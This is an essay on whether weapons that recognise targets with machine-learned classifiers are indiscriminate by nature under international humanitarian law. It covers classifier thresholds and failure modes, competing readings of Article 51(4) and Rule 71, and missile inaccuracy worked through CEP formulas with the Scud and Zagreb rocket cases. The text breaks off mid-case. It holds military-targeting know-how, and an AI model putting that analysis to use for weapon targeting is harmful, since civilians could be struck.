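# Whether weapons that recognise targets by machine learning are indiscriminate by nature under humanitarian law

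## How learned target recognition works in a weapon, and which rules it meets

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing how armed conflicts are fought, prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. These are, roughly, weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot be kept within legal limits. Engineers now build weapons that find their targets with a learned classifier, software that labels sensor data by a rule derived from examples instead of written instructions. Lawyers, governments and humanitarian organisations disagree about whether the prohibition covers these weapons.

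If a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, no commander may use it, however carefully. Any other weapon may be used unless another rule bans it, and the lawfulness of its use is judged attack by attack. A soldier who fires a rifle blindly into a village carries out an indiscriminate attack, but the rifle is still a lawful weapon. Similarly, an army might be barred from releasing a drone over a town where it confuses buses with troop carriers, but still be free to release it over empty desert. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation whose mandate includes promoting humanitarian law, makes this distinction in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025. According to the paper, whether a weapon is banned as indiscriminate depends on all the normal or expected circumstances of its use,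 while whether an attack is indiscriminate depends on the circumstances of that attack.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

The dispute mostly concerns autonomous weapon systems. The US Department of Defense defines these as weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means applying force to it. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat this wording as typical of the standard view, which the ICRC shares. The definition depends on what the weapon does after activation, so it doesn't require artificial intelligence. Landmines meet it, as do missile interceptors that have existed for decades. Lundgren and Wood consider it too broad for most purposes and propose adding terms to suit each debate. Other definitions are too narrow. In 2017 Britain's defence ministry reserved the word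 "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent, and could then state that it had no fully autonomous weapons.

In September 2026 a group of governmental experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted its own characterisation, which covers only lethal systems. It describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points out that this wording leaves unclear how much of a loose network of sensors and computers counts as part of the weapon.

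Software that only advises a human falls outside the ICRC's definition. So does a weapon that steers itself or locks on to a target defined in advance, if it has no part in selecting the target. The same trained classifier can be used in systems that meet the definition and in systems that don't. It can be connected to a screen, where it draws a box around a vehicle and a person decides whether to fire, or to the fuse or steering, where it starts the attack. Its error rate may be the same in both cases, but a person has a chance to catch an error only in the first.

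### One engagement from sensor to strike

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to hit, then dives on it. Operators might set one to search for tanks. In a 2019 discussion paper on target profiles, the British organisation Article 36 summarises what happens next as sensor, analysis, force.

The sensor may be a camera, a thermal imager or a radar, and each image reaches the onboard computer as a grid of numbers. The computer first detects possible targets by finding the patches of the image that might contain one. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the classical method for synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which images the ground through cloud and darkness. A fast screening step discards obvious background, a finer step separates real objects from clutter, and a classification step assigns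 each object a type. Newer detectors often merge these steps. *YOLOatr* (2025) describes one for thermal images, meant for the limited computers on board ground vehicles.

For each candidate patch, the classifier then outputs one raw number per class. Most classifiers convert these numbers into scores that add up to one by raising e to the power of each number and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose the raw numbers are 4 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for bus. The tank score is exp(4) / (exp(4) + exp(1) + exp(0)), or about 0.94, and the truck and bus scores are about 0.05 and 0.02.

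The figure of 0.94 looks like the probability that the object is a tank, but it may be a poor estimate of it. The network divides a total score of one among the classes on its list, and it would do the same for a combine harvester unless the designers had provided a "none of these" class or some other way to reject unfamiliar objects. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured a related error. When the training images showed most vehicle types from the radar angle used in the test but omitted that angle for a few types, the network correctly classified only 9.0% of images of those few, at a gap of 45 degrees. It assigned most of the rest to the types with full coverage. Accuracy was 22.4% when the angle was missing for every type, so including it for the other types made recognition of the omitted ones worse.

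The weapon then compares the score with a confidence threshold. If designers set the threshold at 0.9, a tank score of 0.94 passes, and the weapon attacks by steering into the object, provided its other conditions hold, such as a geographical boundary or a time limit. Nobody looks at the image between activation and impact. The operators know what kind of object the weapon is likely to strike, but probably not which one, or exactly where and when.

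### Written and learned target profiles

The advocacy group Article 36 calls the set of conditions that triggers force a target profile. Every autonomous weapon has one, and in older weapons a person wrote it or built it into the mechanism. A common anti-personnel mine explodes under a weight of more than about 10 kilograms, while an anti-vehicle mine might need 150. Some torpedoes respond to an acoustic signature, and anti-radiation missiles respond to radar emissions. These profiles can be very crude, but anyone can read them and work out what would trigger the weapon. A military lawyer can tell without an experiment that a mine triggered by 10 kilograms will explode under a soldier, a farmer or a child.

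Engineers produce a learned target profile by collecting images, attaching the correct label to each, and running a training procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes the usual check, in which developers split the data at random, train on one part and test on the other. The resulting profile can distinguish a tank from a truck far better than a pressure plate can. But because nobody writes the profile down, its contents have to be inferred from tests, and a random split tests the network only on data similar to its training data.

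Shaya's experiments show that a high test score can hide a network's reliance on the background. On MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicle types that has been the field's main benchmark for more than 25 years, the network scored 99.1%. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained and tested again on the thin frame of ground that remained. The network still identified the vehicle type 73.3% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. On a newer set covering 40 types of civilian vehicle, a network scored 96.8% on unused images from the scenes in its training data and 22.8% on new scenes. Showing it only the vehicle raised its score on new scenes to 30.8%. Using a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did not solve the problem.

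These tests did not involve a weapon, and identifying the exact model among 40 is harder than telling a tank from a car, so the 22.8% cannot be used as a battlefield error rate. But the way the error arose does apply to the battlefield. The network relied on the terrain without being instructed to, and the standard score did not reveal this.

Learned profiles also differ in whether they stay fixed. Engineers can freeze a model so that its internal numbers do not change once the weapon is in use, and the version in use is the one they tested. Its accuracy may still fall as conditions move away from the training data (distribution shift). Colijn and Podar give the example of changed military uniforms. A model that goes on learning adjusts its own numbers after activation, so an image that triggered no strike on Monday could trigger one on Friday without anyone having altered the system. Lundgren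 and Wood argue that such a system almost certainly could not undergo the testing required before a weapon may be fielded, and the ICRC counts this sort of change among the features that may make a weapon indiscriminate by nature. In machine learning generally, developers often take a middle course by retraining a frozen model from time to time and replacing one fixed version with another.

### False positives, false negatives and the threshold

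A classifier produces a false positive when it labels a protected person or object as a target, and a false negative when it misses a real target. Mistaking a howitzer for a tank is also an error, but not a false positive in this sense, because both are ordinarily lawful targets.

Designers can reduce attacks on civilian objects by raising the threshold, but the weapon then misses more military targets. In an invented example, 100 tanks and 100 civilian trucks pass under the sensor. With the threshold at 0.5, the weapon attacks 95 tanks and 12 trucks. At 0.9 it attacks 80 tanks and 3 trucks, and at 0.99 it attacks 55 tanks and 1 truck. The scores of tanks and trucks overlap, so no threshold catches every tank and spares every truck. Moving the threshold doesn't change this overlap, but better training data or a better sensor can reduce it. A high threshold also doesn't prevent errors made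 with high confidence, such as attacking a truck that scores 0.995 because it is parked on ground that the network associates with tanks.

Written profiles involve the same trade-off. Article 36 notes that a very narrow profile will miss intended targets whose sensor readings do not quite fit, while a cruder one will lead to strikes on other things. Raising a mine's trigger from 10 to 150 kilograms spares most people on foot, but a bus will still set it off.

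The choice of threshold is therefore partly a choice about whom errors will harm, since misses mainly hurt the army using the weapon and false positives hurt civilians and others whom the law protects. The share of struck objects that are real targets also depends on how many tanks and how many trucks are in the area.

### What is in service

Many of the autonomous weapons in service do not need learned recognition. Ship defence guns (close-in weapon systems) can pick out an incoming missile by features such as speed, direction and radar return, and active protection systems protect armoured vehicles in a similar way. Anti-radiation missiles home in on enemy radars. According to the ICRC, apart from mines, militaries typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent, and a human operator supervises almost all of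 them in real time.

Learned recognition has spread mainly through drones. In June 2025 Ukraine's Defence Intelligence published details of the V2U, a Russian strike drone in active use on the Sumy front, which it said could "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) adds that the drone's computer is built around an NVIDIA Jetson Orin module, which is well suited to running a neural network. The hardware does not show how often the drone attacks without an operator, and the account comes from the opposing side's intelligence service. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that an operator can also fly the V2U by hand.

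By September 2026, the Russian and Ukrainian armies had both deployed drones that use AI to recognise targets and guide themselves to them, but fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, according to McAuliffe's *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026). *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, likewise found that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and engage targets on their own. In November 2026 a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, described drones and missiles that lock on automatically and keep homing after they lose contact with an operator. It also cited Ukrainian intelligence reports of drones and cruise missiles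 that can search for and choose their own targets. The use of learned recognition in combat is therefore well documented, but the evidence that Russian weapons can find, select and engage targets on their own comes largely from intelligence reports.

### The rules each strike must meet

Every strike must comply with the rules on the conduct of hostilities, whatever method identifies the target. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, sets out the main rules for its parties, and much of their content also binds other states as customary law.

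Distinction is the duty to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A classifier's label is relevant to this duty but does not settle whether an attack complies with it, because "tank" and "truck" are kinds of object, not legal categories.

A military objective is an object that makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank usually qualifies by nature. A civilian van that soldiers have requisitioned qualifies by use, but on the ICRC's reading only while that use lasts. Calibre Defence observes that armoured vehicles and howitzers are easy to recognise because few other things look like them, but that both armies in Ukraine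 rely on civilian vehicles for much of their transport to and from the front. A drone could hardly identify these as targets without detecting uniformed soldiers getting in.

The proportionality rule prohibits an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A recognition model's score of 0.99 for "tank" does not show whether a family is sheltering behind the tank. A person or another part of the system has to account for any civilians nearby.

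Precautions in attack are the steps that people planning and launching an attack must take to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and give warning where circumstances permit. Users of an autonomous weapon must do much of this before activating it, by choosing the target type, area, duration and threshold. The ICRC holds that users must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make.

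The law forbids attacking a person who is hors de combat (out of the fight) through surrender, capture, wounds or unconsciousness, unless they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands. In sensor data, these movements may resemble those of a soldier about to shoulder a weapon and fire. A classifier could correctly label both as "soldier", though the law allows an attack on only the second.

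## The legal test for a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature

Distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to each strike, but the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature applies before anyone has planned a strike. Additional Protocol I has no article on this ban. Lawyers derive it from the protocol's definition of an indiscriminate attack, in Article 51(4), and from one sentence in the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law, the unwritten law that forms when states follow a practice because they consider it binding. Much of the disagreement about learned targeting classifiers is about how to read the word "cannot" in Article 51(4).

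### The wording of Article 51(4) and Rule 71

Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks and defines them in three clauses. Under clause (a), an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective. Clause (b) covers attacks that use a means of combat (a weapon) or a method of combat (a way of using a weapon) that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective". Clause (c) covers attacks that use a method or means "the effects of which cannot be limited as required by this Protocol". In all three cases, the attack must, as a consequence, be "of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians or civilian objects without distinction".

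The conference that drafted the protocol adopted this text by 77 votes to one, with 16 abstentions. France cast the only vote against, arguing that paragraph 4 was so complex that it would hamper a country defending itself against an invader, but it entered no reservation to the provision when it later ratified the protocol. The ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, part of the 2005 study, records that states outside the protocol, such as the United States and India, also use the definition, and that no state has officially proposed a different one. The ICRC concludes that the definition binds all states as custom, in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

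Clause (a) concerns the attacker's conduct, and the weapon may be faultless. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, give the example of an army that has an autonomous weapon whose sensors can tell military from civilian aircraft, but launches it with those sensors switched off in a place where airliners might fly. The weapon was able to make the distinction, so the fault lies in the attack.

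Clauses (b) and (c) concern what the weapon can do, but they describe attacks, and a weapon can fall under them in one place and not in another. The ICRC's *Explosive Weapons with Wide Area Effects* (2022) applies clause (b) to weapons that are too inaccurate to strike a specific target "in all or in certain circumstances". An unguided rocket might be unable to hit a particular building in a town but able to hit an airfield in open country. Firing it at the building would be an indiscriminate attack under clause (b), even if the rocket itself is a lawful weapon.

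Rule 71 of the customary study prohibits the use of "weapons which are by nature indiscriminate". The rule does not define the term, so the ICRC takes a definition from Article 51(4). The study derives Rule 71 from clause (b) alone, but the ICRC's 2025 position paper on autonomous weapons counts a weapon as indiscriminate by nature if it falls under either clause (b) or clause (c). Under both readings, "by nature" means that the incapacity must come from the weapon itself, not from a particular location or a careless crew. The ICRC (2020) has also called the prohibitions on indiscriminate attack absolute and "not subject to feasibility". The duty to take precautions requires only what is feasible, but an army may not use a weapon that cannot be aimed, even if it has nothing better.

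The closing phrase, "without distinction", matters more for classifiers than for older weapons. A pressure mine treats everyone above a certain weight alike. The classifier in the earlier example, which attacked most of the tanks and a few of the civilian trucks, does distinguish between them, but imperfectly. If the phrase meant no distinction at all, hardly any trained classifier could meet the definition. Both camps in the debate expect a weapon to do more than distinguish to some degree. Schmitt and Thurnher discuss systems unable to "reliably distinguish" civilians from combatants, and the summary that the ICRC added to its paper in March 2026 refers to weapons that cannot be "reliably directed". Neither Article 51(4) nor Rule 71 contains the word "reliably", and states have not agreed on a figure for how reliable a weapon must be.

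### Weapons that cannot be aimed and weapons that cannot be contained

In 1944 and 1945 Japan released thousands of balloons carrying bombs into the high winds over the Pacific. They are among the clearest examples of a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, because nobody could influence where a balloon landed once it was in the air. One killed six people on a church outing in Oregon.

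An army could spray a biological weapon precisely onto an enemy barracks, but it could not stop the infection from spreading to civilians. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, quotes the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol, which gives bacteriological warfare and the poisoning of drinking water as examples of means that are indiscriminate by their very nature. The commentary treats these as exceptions and says that in most cases the indiscriminate character of an attack depends on how the attacker uses the weapon. An earlier expert report, the ICRC's *Weapons that may Cause Unnecessary Suffering or have Indiscriminate Effects* (1973), states, "All weapons are capable of being used indiscriminately."

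Clause (c), on containing a weapon's effects, is vaguer than clause (b). It refers to limits that the law requires, and the ICRC concedes that this "begs the question as to what those limitations are". The ICRC finds that practice points to weapons whose effects cannot be controlled in time and space. In its work on explosive weapons, it adds the limits on excessive civilian harm, on severe damage to the natural environment and on releasing dangerous forces. It also cites the 1987 commentary's example of a ten-tonne bomb dropped on a single building, which may land exactly where the crew aimed it and still flatten the neighbouring houses. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of an autonomous cyber weapon whose malware is likely to spread from a network that soldiers and civilians share into purely civilian ones. Clause (c) also has less support in treaties than clause (b), as the two CCW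 protocols on mines repeat the rest of the definition but omit clause (c).

Both camps accept that clause (b) can cover errors in selecting a target as well as errors of flight. A drone might, for example, hit a tractor to within a metre of its aim point because its classifier has labelled the tractor a tank. For the ICRC, a weapon's compliance depends on whether its target profile fits the legal definition of a military objective, whether its sensor can detect the necessary information, whether its software and trigger perform reliably, and whether the strike itself is accurate. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that a system unable to tell civilians from combatants may be a weapon that cannot be aimed.

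Mistaking tractors for tanks is therefore a problem with directing the weapon. The warhead on such a drone is usually small, so a mistaken strike may kill the driver, but its effects do not spread through the district. Limiting the weapon's effects becomes an issue mainly when users cannot predict how the classifier will behave, because the ICRC considers that they have then lost control of those effects as well as the weapon's direction. There is also a dispute over whether a "specific" objective in clause (b) can be any tank in a given valley or must be one tank that a person has identified.

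### Whether the general rule can ban a weapon by itself

Bruun and colleagues quote the ICRC's commentary on Rule 71: "there are differing views on whether the rule itself renders a weapon illegal". On one view, a weapon is illegal only if a specific treaty or customary rule prohibits it. No treaty bans a weapon for using learned recognition, so on this view even a weapon with a very unreliable classifier could be lawful, and only the attacks that soldiers make with it could be unlawful.

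This view has some historical support. States have usually outlawed weapons by name, as they did with biological weapons in 1972. The ICRC's commentary on Rule 71 lists weapons that at least one state has called indiscriminate, including Scud missiles, cluster bombs, landmines and incendiary weapons, but finds too little agreement to conclude that customary law bans them all.

The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, also relies on lists. Article 8(2)(b)(xx) makes it a war crime to use inherently indiscriminate weapons, but only if they are the subject of a comprehensive prohibition and states have included them in an annex. States have never adopted the annex, so the court cannot convict anyone under this provision. This limits only the court's jurisdiction. The provision covers weapons that are inherently indiscriminate "in violation of the international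 law of armed conflict", a phrase that would be odd if that law prohibited no such weapons. Article 10 also preserves existing international law for purposes other than the Statute. Schmitt and Thurnher, who do not favour a wide ban, cite Article 8(2)(b)(xx) among their authorities for the customary prohibition.

The best evidence that the general rule has force of its own is a 1996 advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' principal court. The court considered whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges found no comprehensive and universal ban on nuclear weapons as such. They could have stopped there if only specific bans counted, but they went on to test nuclear weapons against the general principles of humanitarian law. One of these, which the court called "intransgressible", is that states must never use weapons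 "incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets". The court concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally break humanitarian law, but that it could not say whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on that conclusion, and the president's casting vote carried it.

Judge Rosalyn Higgins dissented, partly because she thought the court had avoided the question. She stated the weapons rule more definitely than the majority had. In her view, a weapon is unlawful in itself if it cannot be targeted at a military objective only, even if collateral harm occurs. She also noted that nuclear weapons vary widely in their effects, so the test has to be applied to specific weapons. The same is true of weapons with learned classifiers, which range from drones that search for tanks to drones that search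 for people.

The US Defense Department also treats the general rule as binding, although the United States has not joined Additional Protocol I. Its *Law of War Manual* (July 2023 edition) prohibits inherently indiscriminate weapons, meaning those that cannot be used in accordance with distinction and proportionality, even if no treaty names them. The manual also states that the law of war does not prohibit autonomy in weapons as such.

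In its factsheet on weapons reviews, the ICRC likewise tells lawyers to turn to the general rules if no specific prohibition applies. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 outlawed small explosive projectiles, but Greenwood, in *The law of weaponry*, considers the reasoning in its preamble more important than the ban. The preamble condemned arms that uselessly aggravate the suffering of disabled men, and later treaties turned that idea into a general rule covering all weapons.

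On balance, the general rule can outlaw a weapon that no treaty specifically bans. But it is hard to name a weapon that armies gave up because of this rule alone, so there is little precedent to show which weapons it outlaws.

### One lawful use or every normal use

In November 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which argued that fully autonomous weapons would be unable to tell soldiers from civilians and that governments should ban them. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US Naval War College, answered in *A Reply to the Critics* (2013) and later that year expanded his answer with his colleague Jeffrey Thurnher, an army officer.

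Schmitt and Thurnher's main example is the Scud missile, which Iraq fired at cities during the Gulf War of 1990–91. The cities contained military objectives, but the Scud was too inaccurate to hit any of them reliably, so the attacks were unlawful. Iraq could have lawfully fired the same missile at troops in open desert, and some Scuds did strike very large military installations without seriously endangering civilians. They therefore class the Scud as a lawful weapon that Iraq used unlawfully.

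They then apply this reasoning to autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon sent against a tank formation in remote desert, or against warships far from shipping routes, would endanger no civilians even if it could not tell civilians from combatants at all. On this view, a weapon's inability to distinguish restricts where commanders may use it but does not make the weapon itself unlawful.

Britain had made this argument in the nuclear weapons case, suggesting that a low-yield nuclear weapon used against warships on the high seas, or troops in a sparsely populated area, might cause comparatively few civilian casualties. The court neither accepted nor rejected the argument, noting that no state defending such limited use had specified the precise circumstances that would justify it or shown that it would not escalate.

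If any conceivable lawful use is enough to make a weapon lawful, the ban on weapons that cannot be aimed prohibits very little. Even a balloon bomb could be released a short distance upwind of an isolated garrison. Schmitt and Thurnher apply this idea inconsistently. They remark that many of the bombs dropped from high altitude in the Second World War would count as indiscriminate today, yet a crew could have dropped them on the same desert tank formation. The ban on weapons whose effects cannot be contained is less affected, because infected people can carry a contagious disease out of the desert.

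Schmitt and Thurnher later narrow the argument. They write that an autonomous weapon violates the prohibition only if nobody could ever use it discriminately "given its intended use". Their example is an anti-personnel system designed for cities, which is unlawful in itself if it cannot tell civilians from combatants, because its designers expect it to operate where the two mix. A system meant for places without civilians need not have this ability, but its users must be able to confine it to those places, through its limited range and endurance or programmed boundaries. Arguably they must also be able to limit how long it operates, because few places stay empty of civilians.

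The ICRC's 2025 position paper also refers to expected use but sets a much stricter condition: weapons must be capable of lawful use "in all of the normal or expected circumstances of their use". The ICRC's 2022 formula used "any" instead of "all", defining an indiscriminate weapon as one that cannot be aimed or contained "in any of the normal or expected circumstances of their use". Under the 2022 wording, a weapon is unlawful only if it fails in every normal use, whereas under the 2025 wording it is unlawful if it fails in one. The 2025 paper cites Rule 71 for the definition of an indiscriminate weapon but gives no authority for the word "all".

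One argument for the 2025 wording is that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the individual target. A commander with a Scud can see a city on the map, but a commander with an autonomous drone may not know that tractors trigger it to attack. The rules on individual attacks therefore protect farmers less well, which is an argument for rejecting the weapon earlier.

However, the argument proves much more than the ICRC seems to want. Armies have long fired unguided artillery and rockets into towns, and could expect to do so when they bought them. If failure in one expected setting were enough to make a weapon indiscriminate by nature, much of the world's artillery would be unlawful even on an empty plain. The ICRC itself reported in 2022 that legal experts and state practice generally do not support treating explosive weapons with a wide impact area as indiscriminate by nature.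 It regards their use in populated areas as potentially unlawful under the rules on attacks.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is also difficult to reconcile with a test that requires a weapon to be indiscriminate in "all" circumstances. It requires a state acquiring a new weapon to determine whether its use would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances". According to the commentary that the ICRC quotes, this means the weapon's "normal or expected use". The drafters evidently thought that a weapon could be unlawful in some normal circumstances and lawful in others. But if failure in one setting made a weapon indiscriminate by nature, a state could hardly find that the use of an inaccurate weapon was unlawful only in some circumstances.

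The court's 1996 opinion said that states must never use weapons incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets. The judges must have meant weapons that nobody can use in a way that distinguishes. Taken literally, the sentence would ban nearly every weapon, since even a rifle relies on the soldier holding it to distinguish. On that reading, the opinion does not help the strict side against Schmitt and Thurnher, who defend weapons "completely incapable of distinguishing", because an army can still distinguish by sending a crude weapon where only enemy tanks are present.

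The ICRC's 2022 wording therefore fits the legal material best, and it matches Schmitt and Thurnher's narrower statement in substance. To avoid being indiscriminate by nature, a weapon needs at least one genuine, expected use in which its users can direct it lawfully and keep its effects within limits. Being usable in a desert where nobody intends to fight is not enough.

### A drone that mistakes tractors for tanks

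In a hypothetical case, a loitering munition has a classifier that recognises tanks well but also labels three in ten tractors as tanks. Nobody can intervene after launch, and the army that bought it knows about the flaw. For this example, the error rate is too high for any place where farmers are working, and the tractors there have no military role.

The army may launch the munition over an isolated desert battlefield where the only vehicles are the enemy's, if it can keep the munition there. It may not launch the munition over farmland at ploughing time, because there it cannot be directed at tanks as opposed to tractors, and every launch would be an indiscriminate attack. Lawyers on both sides would agree on this but disagree about whether the munition itself is a banned weapon. The answer depends on where the army expects to use it.

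| Where the army expects to use it | Banned only if no lawful use is conceivable (Schmitt's desert argument at its widest) | Banned if every expected use is unlawful (ICRC in 2022; Schmitt and Thurnher's narrower statement) | Banned if one expected use is unlawful (ICRC in 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert only | Not banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Desert and farmland | Not banned | Not banned | Banned |
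| Farmland only | Not banned | Banned | Banned |

The bottom row shows why the widest version of the desert argument is unattractive. An army that expects to fight only in farmland could buy a munition that attacks tractors and defend it on the grounds that it could be used in a desert on another continent.

If an army plans to use the munition in both desert and farmland, the ICRC's strict 2025 wording would make the munition unlawful even in the desert, where it harms no civilians. This result is strange, but the army could avoid it by ruling out farmland in the operating manual or, better, by programming a boundary that the munition will not cross. The wording would then, in effect, make such restrictions compulsory.

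A weapon's manual can affect whether the weapon is indiscriminate "by nature", because lawyers consider how a weapon is meant to be used. In its 2006 guide to weapons reviews, the ICRC warns reviewers that they cannot judge a weapon separately from its "expected method of use". A sea mine and a land mine, for example, can contain the same explosive but are used differently.

The manual alone does not determine which uses are normal or expected, either. A state does not have to foresee every misuse of a weapon, so one crew that launches the munition over a ploughed field against orders does not make farmland a normal setting. If crews do it every week and their commanders approve, launching over farmland becomes an expected use regardless of the manual. The army would then have to withdraw the munition or fix its classifier under the 2025 wording, but under the 2022 wording it could keep the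 munition as long as it still had a genuine role in the desert, and only the launches over the fields would be violations.

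## How inaccurate a weapon may be

The munition that attacks tractors flies accurately to the wrong object. Many weapons that people have called indiscriminate have a simpler fault. They land far from where the crew aimed them, and engineers can measure that error in metres. If the law sets any numerical limit on a weapon's errors, the cases about inaccurate missiles and rockets are the place to look for it.

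### The V-1 and the V-2

Germany launched V-1 flying bombs and V-2 rockets at London, Antwerp and other cities in 1944 and 1945. The V-1 was a small pilotless aircraft. An autopilot held its course, and a counter turned by a propeller on the nose sent it into a dive after a set distance. The V-2 was a rocket that could steer only while its engine was burning, and then fell like a shell. Crews could hope to hit a city the size of London with either weapon, but not a particular barracks or railway station.

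The ICRC's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I gives the V-2 as an example of a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. It describes such weapons as long-range missiles that cannot be aimed exactly at the objective. "Exactly" cannot be meant literally, since shots and missiles always scatter to some extent.

### Circular error probable

The usual measure of scatter is circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half the shots fall. With a CEP of 500 metres, half of a missile type's shots land more than 500 metres from the aim point.

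A simple formula converts the CEP into the chance of hitting a target of a given size. Suppose the shots centre on the aim point, and that the errors in range and the errors to the side each follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same standard deviation, σ. The chance of landing within a distance R is then 1 − exp(−R²/2σ²). The CEP is the value of R that makes this chance one half, so it equals σ√(2 ln 2), or about 1.18σ. Replacing σ gives:

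P(hit within R) = 1 − 2^(−(R/CEP)²)

A missile with a CEP of 500 metres has about a 0.7 per cent chance of hitting a target with a radius of 50 metres, roughly a large building and its yard. R/CEP is 0.1, so the probability is 1 − 2^(−0.1²), or about 0.007. An army would have to fire 100 of these missiles for an even chance of at least one hit, and about 99 would miss.

| CEP | Building, 50 m radius | Compound, 500 m radius | Air base, 2 km radius |
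|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 100 m | 16% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 500 m | 0.7% | 50% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 m | 0.2% | 16% | 94% |

A missile with a CEP of one kilometre is nearly useless against a building but quite effective against an air base, so the CEP alone cannot show whether a crew can direct a weapon at a specific objective. It also doesn't account for the size of the warhead or who lives where the misses fall. The formula overstates accuracy if the crew has the wrong coordinates or misjudges the wind, because the shots then centre on the wrong place.

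### Iraq's Scuds

The Scuds that Iraq fired in 1991 were less accurate than the Soviet original, because Iraq had modified them to fly further. Human Rights Watch quoted an estimate that the CEP of the Soviet Scud B was no better than 450 metres. The Iraqi version, the al-Husayn, was unlikely to do better than 1,000 metres at a range of 650 kilometres. Gutman and Kuttab, in *Indiscriminate Attack*, give a margin of error of at least 2,000 yards (about 1,800 metres).

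Human Rights Watch's *Civilian Casualties and Damage* judged the lawfulness of the missiles fired at Saudi Arabia by their targets. It would not condemn the use of the al-Husayn against a large air base such as Dhahran, where a missile could be expected to land inside the boundary, but it found the same missile too inaccurate to be lawful against smaller targets in populated parts of Riyadh. On 25 January 1991 a warhead destroyed a wing of an Interior Ministry building there. The US command said that a Patriot interceptor had hit the missile and that the warhead had then "careened into the building". In Human Rights Watch's view, even a direct hit on the intended building would not have helped Iraq's case, because a very inaccurate missile will occasionally hit its target by luck.

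The argument is harder to make when the target is an air base inside a city. Human Rights Watch also quoted a US Army official who said that most of the Scuds fired at Riyadh would have hit an air base or another high-value target if Patriots had not intercepted them. This is plausible, because the formula puts about 79 per cent of missiles with a CEP of one kilometre inside an air base with a radius of 1.5 kilometres. The other 21 per cent would land outside the base, and Riyadh's old airport, which served as a military air base, had residential districts to the south and west. On these figures a crew could direct the missile at the base, and the misses would raise a question of proportionality instead.

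Politicians were less careful to separate the missile from its use. According to Hansard (1991), the record of debates in the British Parliament, the minister Douglas Hogg said on 23 January, "By their nature, Scud attacks are undirected and indiscriminate." He had just spoken of Scuds launched against cities, so even here he was describing a kind of attack more than a kind of missile.

### The rockets fired at Zagreb

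On 1 May 1995 Croatia attacked part of the Republic of Serbian Krajina, a breakaway Serb state on its territory. The Krajina army responded by firing Orkan rockets at Zagreb, the Croatian capital, on 2 and 3 May. Milan Martić, the Krajina president, said publicly that he had given the order. He later stood trial in The Hague before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court.

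The ICTY's trial judgment in *Prosecutor v. Milan Martić* (2007) records that the rockets fell on the city centre mid-morning without warning. They killed five people and injured at least 160. The next day rockets hit a children's hospital and the square in front of the national theatre. A man died of his wounds a month later, a police officer died trying to defuse a bomblet outside the hospital, and 54 people were injured.

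The M-87 Orkan is an unguided rocket that armies use mainly against soldiers and armoured vehicles. The ones that hit Zagreb had cluster warheads, which many states have since renounced by treaty. Each warhead held 288 bomblets of 420 pellets each, or about 121,000 pellets in all, and a pellet can kill at ten metres. The warhead opens at a height of 800 to 1,000 metres and scatters its bomblets over about two hectares.

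The rocket's maximum range is 50 kilometres, and the launchers stood between 47 and 51 kilometres from Zagreb. The rockets scatter more widely the farther they fly. An expert witness, Jožef Poje, calculated from the firing tables that at 49 kilometres they would spread over an ellipse reaching 972 metres from the centre along one axis and 1,032 metres along the other. The judges rounded this to an error of about 1,000 metres in any direction.

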